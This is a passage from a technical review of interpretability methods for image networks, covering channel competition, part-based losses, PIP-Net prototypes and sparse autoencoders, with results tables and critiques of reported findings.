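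A random draw has no useful gradient, so training uses the Gumbel-Softmax method. This adds noise, −log(−log V) with V uniform between 0 and 1, to the logarithm of each unit's probability, and the unit with the largest sum wins. Each unit then wins with exactly its intended probability. Dividing the sums by a temperature, here 0.67, and applying a softmax gives a smooth approximation to that choice. The network uses the single winner to compute its output and the smooth approximation to compute gradients.

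The loss also contains a term that pulls the units' probabilities of winning towards equality. This discourages one unit from winning every time, which would leave the others dead. But it also makes the competition less decisive on each input, which works against specialisation.

In the convolutional form, the channels in a block compete separately at each position. Two channels in the same block can never be active at the same position, but they can be active at different positions in the same image. The rule therefore guarantees population sparsity at each position, but not population sparsity across an image or lifetime sparsity.

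### How much DISCOVER improves interpretability

Panousis and Chatzis trained two sizes of DeiT, a transformer that cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them, and one convolutional network, ResNet-18. They kept the number of units the same and varied only how many competed in each block. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent:

| Units per block | Share of units active | DeiT-Tiny (ImageNet) | DeiT-Small (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 (Places365) |
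|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | Varies | 72.2 | 77.0 | 52.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 72.5 | 77.3 | 53.9 |
| 4 | 25% | | | 51.0 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 71.7 | | 49.5 |
| 12 | 8.3% | | 77.0 | |
| 16 | 6.2% | 71.1 | 76.7 | |
| 24 | 4.2% | 70.5 | | |

Competition between pairs of channels slightly raised accuracy in all three networks, and larger blocks gradually lowered it. Blocks of eight reduced accuracy by 2.75 percentage points in the convolutional ResNet-18 but by only 0.5 in DeiT-Tiny, although the two networks also performed different tasks.

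The reported counts for DeiT-Tiny overstate the reduction in active units. Panousis and Chatzis count 98 per cent of the 768 units in the ordinary network's last block as active on an average image, compared with exactly 48 when units compete in groups of 16. But the ordinary network uses GELU, an activation function that outputs small negative numbers, down to about −0.17, where a ReLU would output zero. In the example they print, the six weakest units all have this minimum value, so the count includes units that a ReLU would have set to zero. Counting only units with substantial outputs would give a fairer comparison.

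To test whether the units became easier to label, Panousis and Chatzis used CLIP-Dissect, which gives each unit the word that best fits its top images. They first measured how often it found the correct class name for the units of the output layer, using four sets of images:

| Images | DeiT-Tiny, no competition (%) | DeiT-Tiny, blocks of 8 (%) | DeiT-Tiny, blocks of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 50.8 |
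| Broden | 68.8 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet | 95.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet and Broden | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Average printed in the paper | 78.00 | 78.05 | 78.30 |
| Average of the four rows | 78.00 | 78.05 | 77.25 |

With blocks of 16, the four rows average 77.25, so labelling accuracy fell by 0.75 percentage points. The printed averages imply a gain of 0.3 points, which would be very small.

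Panousis and Chatzis also highlight a 10-point gain on CIFAR-100, from 46.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 56.1 per cent for DeiT-Small with blocks of 12. These are different kinds of network, and the much smaller DeiT-Tiny reaches 53.0 per cent without competition. The paper's table has no ordinary DeiT-Small, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the blocks.

The output layer is the wrong place to look for an effect of competition, because its units do not compete in blocks and class labels determine what each unit should represent. Labels do not specify what hidden units should represent, so hidden units might benefit from competition.

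In a second test, on the last layer of DeiT-Tiny, Panousis and Chatzis compared the units' descriptions with the class names by cosine similarity. They used eight combinations of images and candidate words, each with two text encoders, for a total of 16 comparisons. With CLIP-Dissect's preferred formula for choosing the descriptions, the competitive network with blocks of 16 scored higher than the ordinary one in every comparison, but the gains were small. For example, with ImageNet images and 20,000 common words, the similarity rose from 0.613 to 0.646 with one encoder and from 0.176 to 0.193 with the other. With a second formula, the competitive network scored lower in 3 of the 16 comparisons, so its advantage is less consistent than they describe.

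The other evidence is a list of concepts for individual images, but a short list of active units saves time only if the labels are right. For one image, the seven strongest units of the network with blocks of eight had labels such as "white plumage" and "a fox", but also "a cucumber plant" and "cabbage-like leaves". No single animal fits all of these, so some units either had the wrong labels or responded to more than one thing.

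For ResNet-18, the main text reports accuracy and the share of active units but no labelling results, so there is almost no evidence that the convolutional form of this method improves interpretability. One could test this directly by counting the unique detectors in the hidden layers of two ResNet-18s, one with blocks and one without, as Bau and colleagues did for rotated channels. The Monosemanticity Score would be less suitable because exact zeros can raise it even if the top images stay the same.

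### Divisive normalisation

Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, let strong channels weaken others without choosing a winner. They divide each activation by a number that grows with the average activation of all the channels at that position. If *M* is this average and M_max is its highest value anywhere in the image, the normalised activation is

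```
z = y / (0.1 M_max + 0.9 M)
```

Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 at two positions. The average over all channels is 1 at the first position and 4 at the second, which is the highest average in the image. The channel's normalised activations are 2 / 1.3 = 1.54 and 2 / 4 = 0.5, so it is weaker where other channels are strong.

This division alone does not make the activity at a position sparser, because it divides every channel there by the same number. A later step creates the sparsity by keeping about 20 per cent of each channel's activations in an image and setting the rest to zero. A channel therefore tends to stay active at positions where its activation is large relative to those of the other channels.

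Cekic and colleagues also added a Hebbian and an anti-Hebbian term to the classification loss. At each position, the Hebbian term rewards high activations in the top 10 per cent of channels, and the anti-Hebbian term penalises activity in the rest. They applied all these changes to the first six blocks of VGG-16 and trained it on CIFAR-10 with class labels.

Activity became sparser in all six blocks. Accuracy fell from 92.5 to 87.3 per cent on clean images but rose from 26.6 to 64.0 per cent on noisy ones. Removing any one component lowered accuracy on noisy images, to 50.4 per cent without the extra loss terms, 46.7 per cent with batch normalisation in place of the division, and 37.5 per cent without the threshold. The threshold, which compares positions within one channel, therefore mattered more than the steps that compare channels directly. Cekic and colleagues cite lack of interpretability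 as one motive but did not measure whether the channels became easier to interpret.

### Competition during training only

*Self-Ablating Transformers: More Interpretability, Less Sparsity* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) measured interpretability more thoroughly, though in a small language model trained on children's stories. During training, extra weights called gates choose the *k* most relevant units in each group and switch off the others. The loss is the sum of this restricted model's error and the error of the same model with every unit on. The gates are removed after training, so the finished model has the standard form.

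They tried values of *k* from 1 to 8 and two designs, one in which each layer makes its own choice and another that chooses for all layers at once. The table compares the eight resulting models with an ordinary one:

| Measure | Ordinary model | Models trained with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Connections needed for one grammatical task | 79 | 30 to 70 |
| Active latents in a sparse autoencoder fitted to the model | 7.22 | 4.01 to 5.48 |
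| Perplexity (lower is better) | 5.73 | 6.47 to 6.97 |
| L1 norm | 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.76 |

For one of the eight models, they also had a larger language model describe each unit and use the description to predict the unit's activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.41 to 0.46. Competition during training can have some effect on units even after it ends, although it made the model worse at predicting text. Stricter competition did not always help. With separate choices in each layer, the grammatical task needed 54 connections when *k* was 2 but 30 when it was 4.

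Ferrao and colleagues conclude from the higher L1 norm that the models became less sparse as they became more interpretable. They define the norm in one place as a property of the activations and in another as a property of the weights. Under either definition, a higher norm is not enough to show that the models became less sparse, because an L1 norm depends on the size of the values as well as on how many are zero. The list (0, 0, 0, 4) has a norm of 4 and the list (1, 1, 1, 0.5) has a norm of 3.5, although the first is much sparser. The models may have fewer but stronger activations, or larger weights with no fewer zeros.

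### Competition between positions and the emergence of parts

The top-k rule of Li and colleagues, which made classifiers rely more on shape, has the opposite structure to the blocks in *DISCOVER*. The rule makes positions compete within each channel, but channels do not compete with one another, so two channels can keep the same positions and represent the same thing.

The rule affects even networks that were trained without it. Li and colleagues added it to AlexNet and VGG-16 after ordinary training and tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the rule kept only the strongest 10 or 20 per cent of positions in each channel, the networks classified images by shape about as often as, or more often than, the best vision transformers in the comparison.

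They also checked whether the strength of the surviving activations matters, by replacing all of them in a channel with their average. This leaves a map of where the channel is active and a single number for how strongly. The table gives accuracy on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, with the original images and with versions whose textures come from unrelated pictures:

| Network | Set 1, original (%) | Set 1, new textures (%) | Set 2, original (%) | Set 2, new textures (%) |
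|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 87.8 | 49.3 | 81.3 | 52.4 |
| Strongest 20 per cent of positions | 89.4 | 55.4 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| The same positions, averaged strength | 84.9 | 56.8 | 75.5 | 53.1 |

With averaged strengths, accuracy on the new textures stayed higher than the ordinary network's in both sets, though only slightly in the second. Much of the information about shape therefore lies in where a channel is active. This is encouraging for inspecting channels through heatmaps, which show those locations.

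In a network that generates images, Li and colleagues found that the surviving positions were scattered early in training and gradually joined into connected regions that matched parts of the objects. They suggest that neighbouring positions tend to survive together because their activations are similar, while positions that belong to different parts receive different gradients and separate. However, the rule does not require a channel to stay on the same part from one image to the next.

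## Losses that tie each channel to one object part

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) introduced a loss meant to make each channel detect the same object part across images. The loss rewards a channel for responding at a single place in images of one class and for not responding to other classes. The method needs no part annotations, and training determines which part each channel detects. PIP-Net (2023) has a similar aim but relies less on class labels.

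### Templates and a mask

A part can appear anywhere in an image, so the method needs to know what a good feature map looks like for every possible position. For a map of *n* by *n* positions, Zhang and colleagues define n² positive templates, each centred on a different position. A template's values fall with distance from its centre:

```
t = τ × max(1 − β d / n, −1)
```

Here *d* is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the centre, β is 4 and τ is a small positive constant. One negative template, with the value −τ everywhere, represents an image without the part.

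For each image, the network finds the channel's strongest activation and chooses the positive template centred there as a mask. It multiplies the feature map by the mask, position by position, and sets negative results to zero. Suppose the map is 8 by 8 and only one row contains any activity. Leaving out τ, the row changes as follows:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
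| Mask | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second peak, with a height of 4, disappears. The mask is a looser version of spatial winner-take-all because it keeps the strongest activation and a small area around it. It applies to images of every class, since the class of a new image is unknown in advance.

### The filter loss

The mask removes stray activations after the channel produces them, while the loss trains the channel not to produce them. The loss measures how well a map fits a template by multiplying the two position by position and summing the products. In the example, the fit is 4.5 for the template centred on the 6, −5.5 for the one centred on the 4, and −15 for the negative template. Without the stray 4, the best fit would rise to 8.5.

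The loss converts each fit into a probability and computes the negative mutual information between feature maps *x* and templates *T*:

```
p(x | T) = exp(fit of x to T) / Z_T
loss     = − Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x | T) log [ p(x | T) / p(x) ]
```

Z_T is the sum of exp(fit) over all training images. Zhang and colleagues chose constants that give every template the same prior probability, 1 / (n² + 1). Mutual information is then high when each feature map clearly matches one template.

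Zhang and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus two uncertainty terms. The first is the uncertainty about whether a map matches the positive templates or the negative one, which is low when the channel is clearly active on one class and nearly inactive on the others. The second is the uncertainty about which position the map matches, if it matches any. It is almost zero for a map with one compact peak and one bit for a map that matches two positions equally well.

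The method uses class labels to assign each channel the class whose images activate it most on average. On images of that class, training pulls the channel's feature map towards the template centred on the map's strongest activation. On all other images, training pulls the map towards the negative template, which lowers activity everywhere.

Neither kind of uncertainty depends on whether the channel responds to the same part in different images. A channel could respond to heads in half of all dog photographs and to paws in the other half, with one clean peak each time, and still have a low loss. Applying the same weights to every image makes a channel more likely to find the same part each time, but polysemantic channels show that this doesn't always happen. Whether a channel responds to only one part therefore has to be measured.

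### Part interpretability and location instability

Zhang and colleagues use two measures, both of which require part annotations for the test images. One, part interpretability, adapts the IoU score of Bau and colleagues. A channel matches a part in an image if the IoU between the channel's strongest activations and the labelled part exceeds 0.2. For each part, they compute the share of images containing that part in which the channel matches it. The channel's score is the highest of these shares. The labelled parts are fairly coarse, and for birds they are only the head, torso, legs and tail.

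Location instability measures how much a channel's strongest activation varies in its distance from landmarks such as the head. Each distance is divided by the length of the image's diagonal. The instability is the standard deviation of this normalized distance over the channel's top 100 images, averaged over landmarks. If the distance to the head is 0.05 in half the images and 0.45 in the other half, the standard deviation is 0.2. If it is always about 0.25, the standard deviation is close to zero, even if the activation doesn't fall on a named part.

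This second measure fails for bodies that change shape. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the longer journal version of the work, gives the example of a snake, whose head and tail move relative to each other. The measure also ignores direction. The landmarks for birds are the head, back and tail, which lie along the middle of the body, so a channel that switched between the left and right wings could have low instability.

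### Results for AlexNet and VGG

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks already trained to classify ImageNet images. They applied the mask and the loss to the last convolutional layer and to a new layer added on top. The table gives averages for networks that were each trained to distinguish one of six animals from other images. The first number in each pair is for the ordinary network and the second is for the modified one.

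| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.7 → 95.4 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.8 → 94.2 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.7 → 95.5 |

Both measures improved in all four networks, but accuracy fell. VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent. When a single network had to tell the six animals apart, however, accuracy rose, from 89.7 to 91.6 per cent for VGG-16 and from 78.2 to 86.1 per cent for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer channels early in training make later learning easier. Some of the gain may also come from the extra convolutional layer, which the ordinary networks in this comparison lacked.

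The journal version separates the effects of the extra layer, the mask and the loss. For VGG-16 on the six animals, location instability in the top layer was as follows:

| Version of VGG-16 | Location instability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.139 |
| With an extra ordinary layer | 0.125 |
| With the mask but no filter loss | 0.094 |
| With the mask and the filter loss | 0.096 |

The mask thus accounts for nearly all of the improvement beyond that from the extra layer, and the same is true of the other three networks. The loss had a clearer effect one layer below, where adding it to the mask reduced instability from 0.134 to 0.126 and raised the share of a channel's activation inside the mask from 37 to 57 per cent. The effects of the mask and the loss on part interpretability are harder to separate, because Zhang and colleagues measured it after applying the mask and give no figures for networks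 without the loss.

The loss also made channels favour one class more strongly. In the VGG-16 trained to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each animal, the average peak activation rose from 40.5 to 948.9 on a channel's own class and from 12.9 to 81.5 on other classes. Large activations make the fits to different templates differ more, so training may have reduced the uncertainty partly by magnifying activations.

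When Zhang and colleagues named the channels' parts by hand, 56 per cent of the channels in the cat network detected eyes and another 33 per cent detected the nose and mouth. The loss treats each channel separately, so it doesn't prevent many channels from learning the same part.

### What the loss excludes

The loss assumes that each image contains one object and that each part belongs to one class and appears in only one place in the image. Like the spatial rule of Makhzani and Frey, it is therefore unsuited to textures and repeated parts. Eyes can still fit the assumption if separate channels learn the left and the right eye, which have different surroundings. Zhang and colleagues assume that repeated shapes are usually textures and that classes do not share parts. The loss would therefore penalize a wheel channel that responds equally to cars, buses and bicycles, even though that channel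 has a clear meaning.

Assigning each channel to one class also limits the number of classes. A layer with 512 channels has too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The journal version acknowledges this problem, and the original paper leaves textures and shared parts to future work.

Zhang and colleagues did not test residual networks such as ResNet. Skip connections in these networks add a layer's input to its output, so a single feature map can contain patterns from several filters. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) later applied the loss to ResNet-18. Accuracy on the six single-animal tasks fell from 97.8 to 93.3 per cent, a larger drop than in any of the four original networks.

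Shen and colleagues' own method drops the templates and divides a layer's channels into groups. Two channels are similar if their activations rise and fall together across positions and images. The loss rewards similarity within groups and penalises it between them:

```
loss = − Σ over groups of (similarity within the group / similarity between the group and all channels)
```

Training alternates between updating the network and regrouping the channels. A group can represent a pattern of any shape, including a patch of sky, because its channels only have to be active in the same places. Separating the groups also makes the layer cover different patterns, which Zhang and colleagues' loss does not do.

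With this method, ResNet-18 reached 96.9 per cent accuracy and VGG-16 reached 97.1. Shen and colleagues also measured how evenly each channel's activity was spread over labelled parts and background. When channels covered the same share of the image, those trained in groups kept more consistently to one labelled area than those trained with the earlier loss. But with five groups, the usual setting, a layer of 512 channels represents only about five patterns. For tasks with several classes, another term pushes different groups towards different classes, so the method still discourages shared parts.

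### PIP-Net

PIP-Net removes the assignment of channels to classes. Like earlier classifiers such as ProtoPNet, it explains its decisions with prototypes, which are typical image patches such as a bird's beak. The earlier classifiers encourage images of the same class to have the same prototypes. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a class defined as "sun or dog", for which such a network could learn a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs.

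In PIP-Net, each channel of the last convolutional layer is a prototype. At each position, a softmax divides the patch among the channels. A channel's presence score is its largest share anywhere in the image. A class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a non-negative weight.

Training begins without labels. The network receives two altered copies of each image, for example with different colours, and an alignment loss rewards it for assigning matching patches to the same channel. If z′ and z″ are the lists of shares for the same patch in the two copies, the loss is

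```
alignment loss = − average over patches of log(z′ · z″)
```

With two channels, shares of (1, 0) in both copies give a dot product of 1 and a loss of 0. Shares of (0.5, 0.5) in both copies agree just as well, but their dot product is 0.5 and their loss is 0.69. The loss is therefore lowest when both copies put their entire share in the same channel.

A network could satisfy this loss by assigning every patch to the same channel. To prevent this, Nauta and colleagues add a term that keeps every channel in use. If *s* is the sum of a channel's presence scores over a mini-batch, the term is the average of −log(tanh(s)) over all channels, with a tiny constant inside the logarithm to keep it finite. It is very large when *s* is near zero, 0.27 when *s* is 1 and only 0.005 when *s* is 3. One or two clear appearances in a mini-batch are therefore nearly enough to satisfy the term, and it doesn't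 penalize channels that are active often. The lifetime rule of Makhzani and Frey, by contrast, gives every channel the same quota.

After ten rounds of this training, a second phase adds class labels and a classification loss, and encourages most of the weights between channels and classes to become zero. Ordinary training would stop improving these weights too early. For class scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, a softmax already gives the second class 98 per cent of the probability, so the loss does little to remove irrelevant weights. During training, PIP-Net replaces each score *s* with log(s² + 1), which lowers this figure to 85 per cent.

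A PIP-Net channel can respond at several positions and contribute to several classes, so it can represent repeated parts, shared parts and textures. Nauta and colleagues mention possible channels for human skin, tree leaves and anything bright blue. But the network uses only the largest share for each channel, so it cannot count the wheels in an image.

### Sparsity, accuracy and part purity

The table gives results for two standard networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. The fourth column gives the number of channels that are present in an average image and have a nonzero weight for at least one class, with the number for the predicted class in brackets.

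| Images | Network | Channels in use | Channels per image | Zero weights (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | ConvNeXt | 495 | 10 (4) | 99.3 | 84.3 |
| 200 bird species | ResNet-50 | 731 | 12 (5) | 99.7 | 82.0 |
| 196 car models | ConvNeXt | 515 | 9 (4) | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| 196 car models | ResNet-50 | 669 | 11 (4) | 99.8 | 86.5 |
| 37 cat and dog breeds | ConvNeXt | 172 | 4 (2) | 99.4 | 92.0 |
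| 37 cat and dog breeds | ResNet-50 | 346 | 8 (5) | 99.5 | 88.5 |

A person therefore has to inspect only a few channels to follow a prediction. On the birds, ProtoPNet reached 79.2 per cent accuracy with 2,000 prototypes. ProtoPool, another prototype network, reached 85.5 per cent with 202 prototypes but used all of them for every image. On PartImageNet, a set of 158 ImageNet classes with labelled parts, PIP-Net reached 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

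Nauta and colleagues judged the channels by part purity instead of asking people to interpret them. They took the ten bird patches that most activated each channel and calculated how many contained the centre of the same labelled part. On test images, the average purity was as follows:

| Method | After training without class labels | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.60 | 0.93 |
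| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | | 0.46 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet-50 | | 0.36 |

Class labels account for a large part of the final purity. Even the first phase depends partly on labels, because the networks start from pretrained weights, which usually come from training on labelled images for these architectures. The choice of network also made a bigger difference than the choice between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet. The comparison does not include an ordinary ConvNeXt, so it does not show how much of the 0.93 comes from PIP-Net's losses.

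Part purity can also miss a channel's second meaning if it appears only in patches ranked below the top ten. On PartImageNet, Nauta and colleagues counted every patch in which a channel was clearly present and obtained an average purity of 92 per cent. That test covered more patches but was more lenient, since a patch only had to overlap the part. Neither test proves that the patch caused the activation, because a position in a late layer receives information from a large area of the image.

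Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained PIP-Net with ResNet-50 and a coarser grid of 7 by 7 positions. Its accuracy on birds was only 74.0 per cent, but higher than ProtoPNet's 70.2 and ProtoPool's 67.3 under the same conditions. Again, 99.3 per cent of the class weights were zero. PIP-Net's channels responded at more distinct places than those of the other networks, partly because of the softmax. However, they covered more background than ProtoPNet's, and a channel that responds to leaves or sky does not represent an object part, even though it may be easy to name.

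### Splitting channels that still mix parts

The alignment loss compares two copies of the same image, not two different birds. A channel for both suns and dogs could satisfy it perfectly, provided the other channels all found something else to represent. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, found such mixtures in trained PIP-Nets, including a channel that responded to throats and heads of different colours. They split a mixed channel in three steps:

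1. Copy the channel's weights and its connections to the classes.
2. Sort the patches that activate it most into two groups, and collect a third set of patches that activate other channels.
3. Retrain only the two copies, so that each responds to one group and neither responds to the third set.

The softmax helps separate the copies, because a larger share for one leaves less for the other. Lecomte and colleagues had proposed duplicating fused units in a similar way, but they relied on random noise to make the copies diverge. Here, either a person sorts the patches or a program groups those with similar activations. If a person sorts them, their choices are a form of concept label, so the split channels were not learned without concept labels.

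*PiPS* (2026) adds prototypes to image segmentation models after training, and divides objects into parts in scenes with several objects. *OPAL* (2026) instead trains the prototypes together with the classifier in a single stage. It argues that prototypes added to a frozen network can be no better than the features the network has already learned.

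## Sparse codes fitted to a network that is already trained

Most of the constraints described so far act while a network learns. Using them to inspect an existing classifier would mean retraining it, which produces a different and often less accurate network. Much recent work instead leaves the network unchanged and learns a sparse code for its activations. The code can have many more latents than the layer has channels, so each feature could get its own latent even if the layer stores its features in superposition.

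### A sparse autoencoder at every position

A convolutional layer with 512 channels and a grid of 14 by 14 positions describes an image with 196 lists of 512 numbers. A sparse autoencoder usually treats each list as a separate training example, *x*, and ignores where in the image it came from. The encoder turns *x* into a longer list of latents, *z*, and the decoder rebuilds *x* from them:

```
z         = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
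rebuilt x = W_dec z + b_dec
```

Here W_enc and W_dec are weights, and b_enc and b_dec are constants learned in training. Each latent's column in W_dec is a direction in the layer's space. Putting a latent's values back on the grid produces a feature map, which a person can inspect in the same way as a channel's.

The original version adds an L1 penalty on the latents to the squared reconstruction error. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes this as competition for a limited budget, in which a latent's activation must be justified by better reconstruction. As in sparse coding, training could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking them and lengthening their directions. Jacquier and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

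The top-k version drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input. It applies the winner-take-all rule of Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder to a network's activations instead of pixels, and selects the latents separately at each position.

Suppose a layer of two channels stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The third feature excites both channels, so both are polysemantic. An autoencoder with *k* = 1 has one latent for each direction. When the third feature appears alone, the three latents match it with strengths 0.71, 0.71 and 1, so the autoencoder keeps only the third. An L1 penalty leads to the same choice, because the penalty is 1 for using the third latent alone and 1.41 for using the other two together.

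However, if the first two features appear at the same position, the activations are (1, 1). The third latent then wins with a strength of 1.41, although its feature is absent. The autoencoder cannot avoid this error, because a strong third feature would produce the same activations. It can separate features in superposition only if they rarely appear together.

Dead units are a problem here too. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) cites an L1 autoencoder for a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Jacquier and colleagues add a loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the selected latents missed. Bozoukov uses the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, so a latent's encoder weights change whenever its decoder direction does.

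Some studies average the activations over all positions before fitting the code. *SALVE* (2025), for example, fits an L1 autoencoder to the 512 averaged channels of a ResNet-18. Each image then needs only one code, but the latents cannot show where a pattern occurs.

### Curve detectors missing from InceptionV1's channels

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are a good test for sparse autoencoders because researchers had already measured how each channel responds to curves of every orientation. No channel detected curves at some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) fitted L1 autoencoders to five early layers, with two to eight times as many latents as inputs. Each autoencoder saw 5 billion activation vectors, taken from ten positions per image. Most positions show background and produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled positions with strong activations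 more often.

Some latents closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. Gorton showed this with artificial curves of varying orientation and radius, which is stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking photographs. Gorton did not test whether later layers use the new detectors.

Gorton also found that latents can split a polysemantic channel. One channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. The three latents that contributed most to it were one detector for each orientation and a mixed latent that responded to both. In two other autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties, the mixed latent's maximum activation fell, while the other two latents' rose. A mixed latent can therefore result from the penalty's strength, and there is no obvious way to choose that strength when the correct features are unknown.

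In another case, a channel that prefers boundaries with fur on one side split into a detector for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries. Gorton checked such latents against images from ten activation levels, from weakest to strongest, which guards against latents that look coherent only in their top images. But these are selected examples, and Gorton describes the paper as a very early report that does not defend the trend systematically.

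In later layers, InceptionV1 processes its input in parallel branches with filters of different sizes. An autoencoder fitted to only one branch can miss features that combine several. Gorton first fitted autoencoders to single branches of two layers, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. But when Gorton fitted an autoencoder to a whole layer, even the most concentrated latent had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the branch with 5-by-5 filters.

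### Other convolutional networks

Bozoukov applied top-k autoencoders to the five middle layers of InceptionV1, using all of a layer's branches together as input. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many latents as its input had channels, and kept 32 latents at each position. In four of the five layers, latents concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch mostly detected animals, including animals facing left or right, while a 1-by-1 branch held many colour latents. But the animal-part latents in one layer had only about 40 to 60 per cent of their weight in the 5-by-5 branch.

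Bozoukov removed latents and observed the effect on the next layer, tracing a path from latents for left-facing and right-facing animals to latents for animal faces, and then to latents for white fur and dogs' legs. The evidence again consists of examples. Bozoukov trained only on the ten strongest positions in each image, so the latents may represent objects better than backgrounds such as sky or grass.

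Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, studied a convolutional network trained to distinguish healthy neurons from neurons with three Parkinson's mutations. They used a gated autoencoder, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. In their examples, single channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, while single latents responded to one structure, such as the nuclear envelope. The table shows how an autoencoder with 4,096 latents changed as the sparsity penalty increased. The last column is the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses the latents.

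| Penalty strength | Active latents | Variance left unexplained (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24 | 89.5 |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40 | 89.9 |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72 | 88.2 |

A linear classifier on the original network was 90.3 per cent accurate. Park and colleagues chose the strongest penalty when interpreting the latents, so the structures they show come from a code that leaves 72 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained. High accuracy does not rule out large omissions, because distinguishing four classes may require only a small part of what the layer represents.

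Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition instead of naming features. They calculate each latent's share of the total activation over many inputs. The perplexity of these shares, a measure that Huesmann and colleagues applied to channels, gives an effective number of features. Four latents with equal shares give 4, while shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give about 2.6. The degree of superposition is the effective number of features divided by the number of channels, so a value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has channels. In small artificial networks with known features, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

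On another artificial task, Bereska and colleagues found that the estimate levelled off as they added latents if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. They did this for networks, including small convolutional ones, trained on images altered to fool them. Such training raised the effective number of features by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. The amount of superposition thus seems to depend on the task and the training as well as on the number of channels, although the accuracy of these estimates depends on the quality of the autoencoders used to make them.

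### Penalties added to top-k selection

Researchers introduced top-k autoencoders to avoid the shrinkage and dead units that an L1 penalty causes. Jacquier and colleagues (June 2026) found that a penalty can still help if it acts before the top *k* activations are selected. They tested an off-support L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations outside the top *k*, and the L1/L2 ratio, which is the sum of all the activations divided by their Euclidean norm.

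Suppose *k* is 2 and four latents have activations of 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the selection keeps the 5 and the 4. The off-support penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, and training can lower it without weakening the two selected latents. The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm is 13/√51, or about 1.82. It falls if the unselected latents shrink, but also if the 5 grows at the expense of the 4, so minimizing it concentrates the code in the very strongest latents.

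Activations outside the top *k* do not affect the reconstruction, so ordinary training leaves them unconstrained. A latent may then nearly enter the top *k* on many images that have little to do with its main concept, and enter it on some of them. The off-support penalty is meant to keep a latent near zero unless it is one of the latents that best describe the image.

Both penalties ignore latents not selected for any image in the mini-batch, because nothing would counteract the penalty on them. In one test on CLIP, this exemption reduced the number of dead latents under the off-support penalty from 2,514 to 40, out of 8,192. An L1 penalty that also covered the selected latents damaged the reconstruction much more and produced a lower peak Monosemanticity Score.

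Jacquier and colleagues fitted the autoencoders to three image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with class labels. The table gives average scores on ImageNet. Purity is the binary version.

| Encoder | k | Monosemanticity, top-k alone | With off-support L1 | With ratio | Purity, top-k alone | With off-support L1 | With ratio |
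|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| CLIP | 64 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 0.150 | 0.207 | 0.164 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 | 0.103 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
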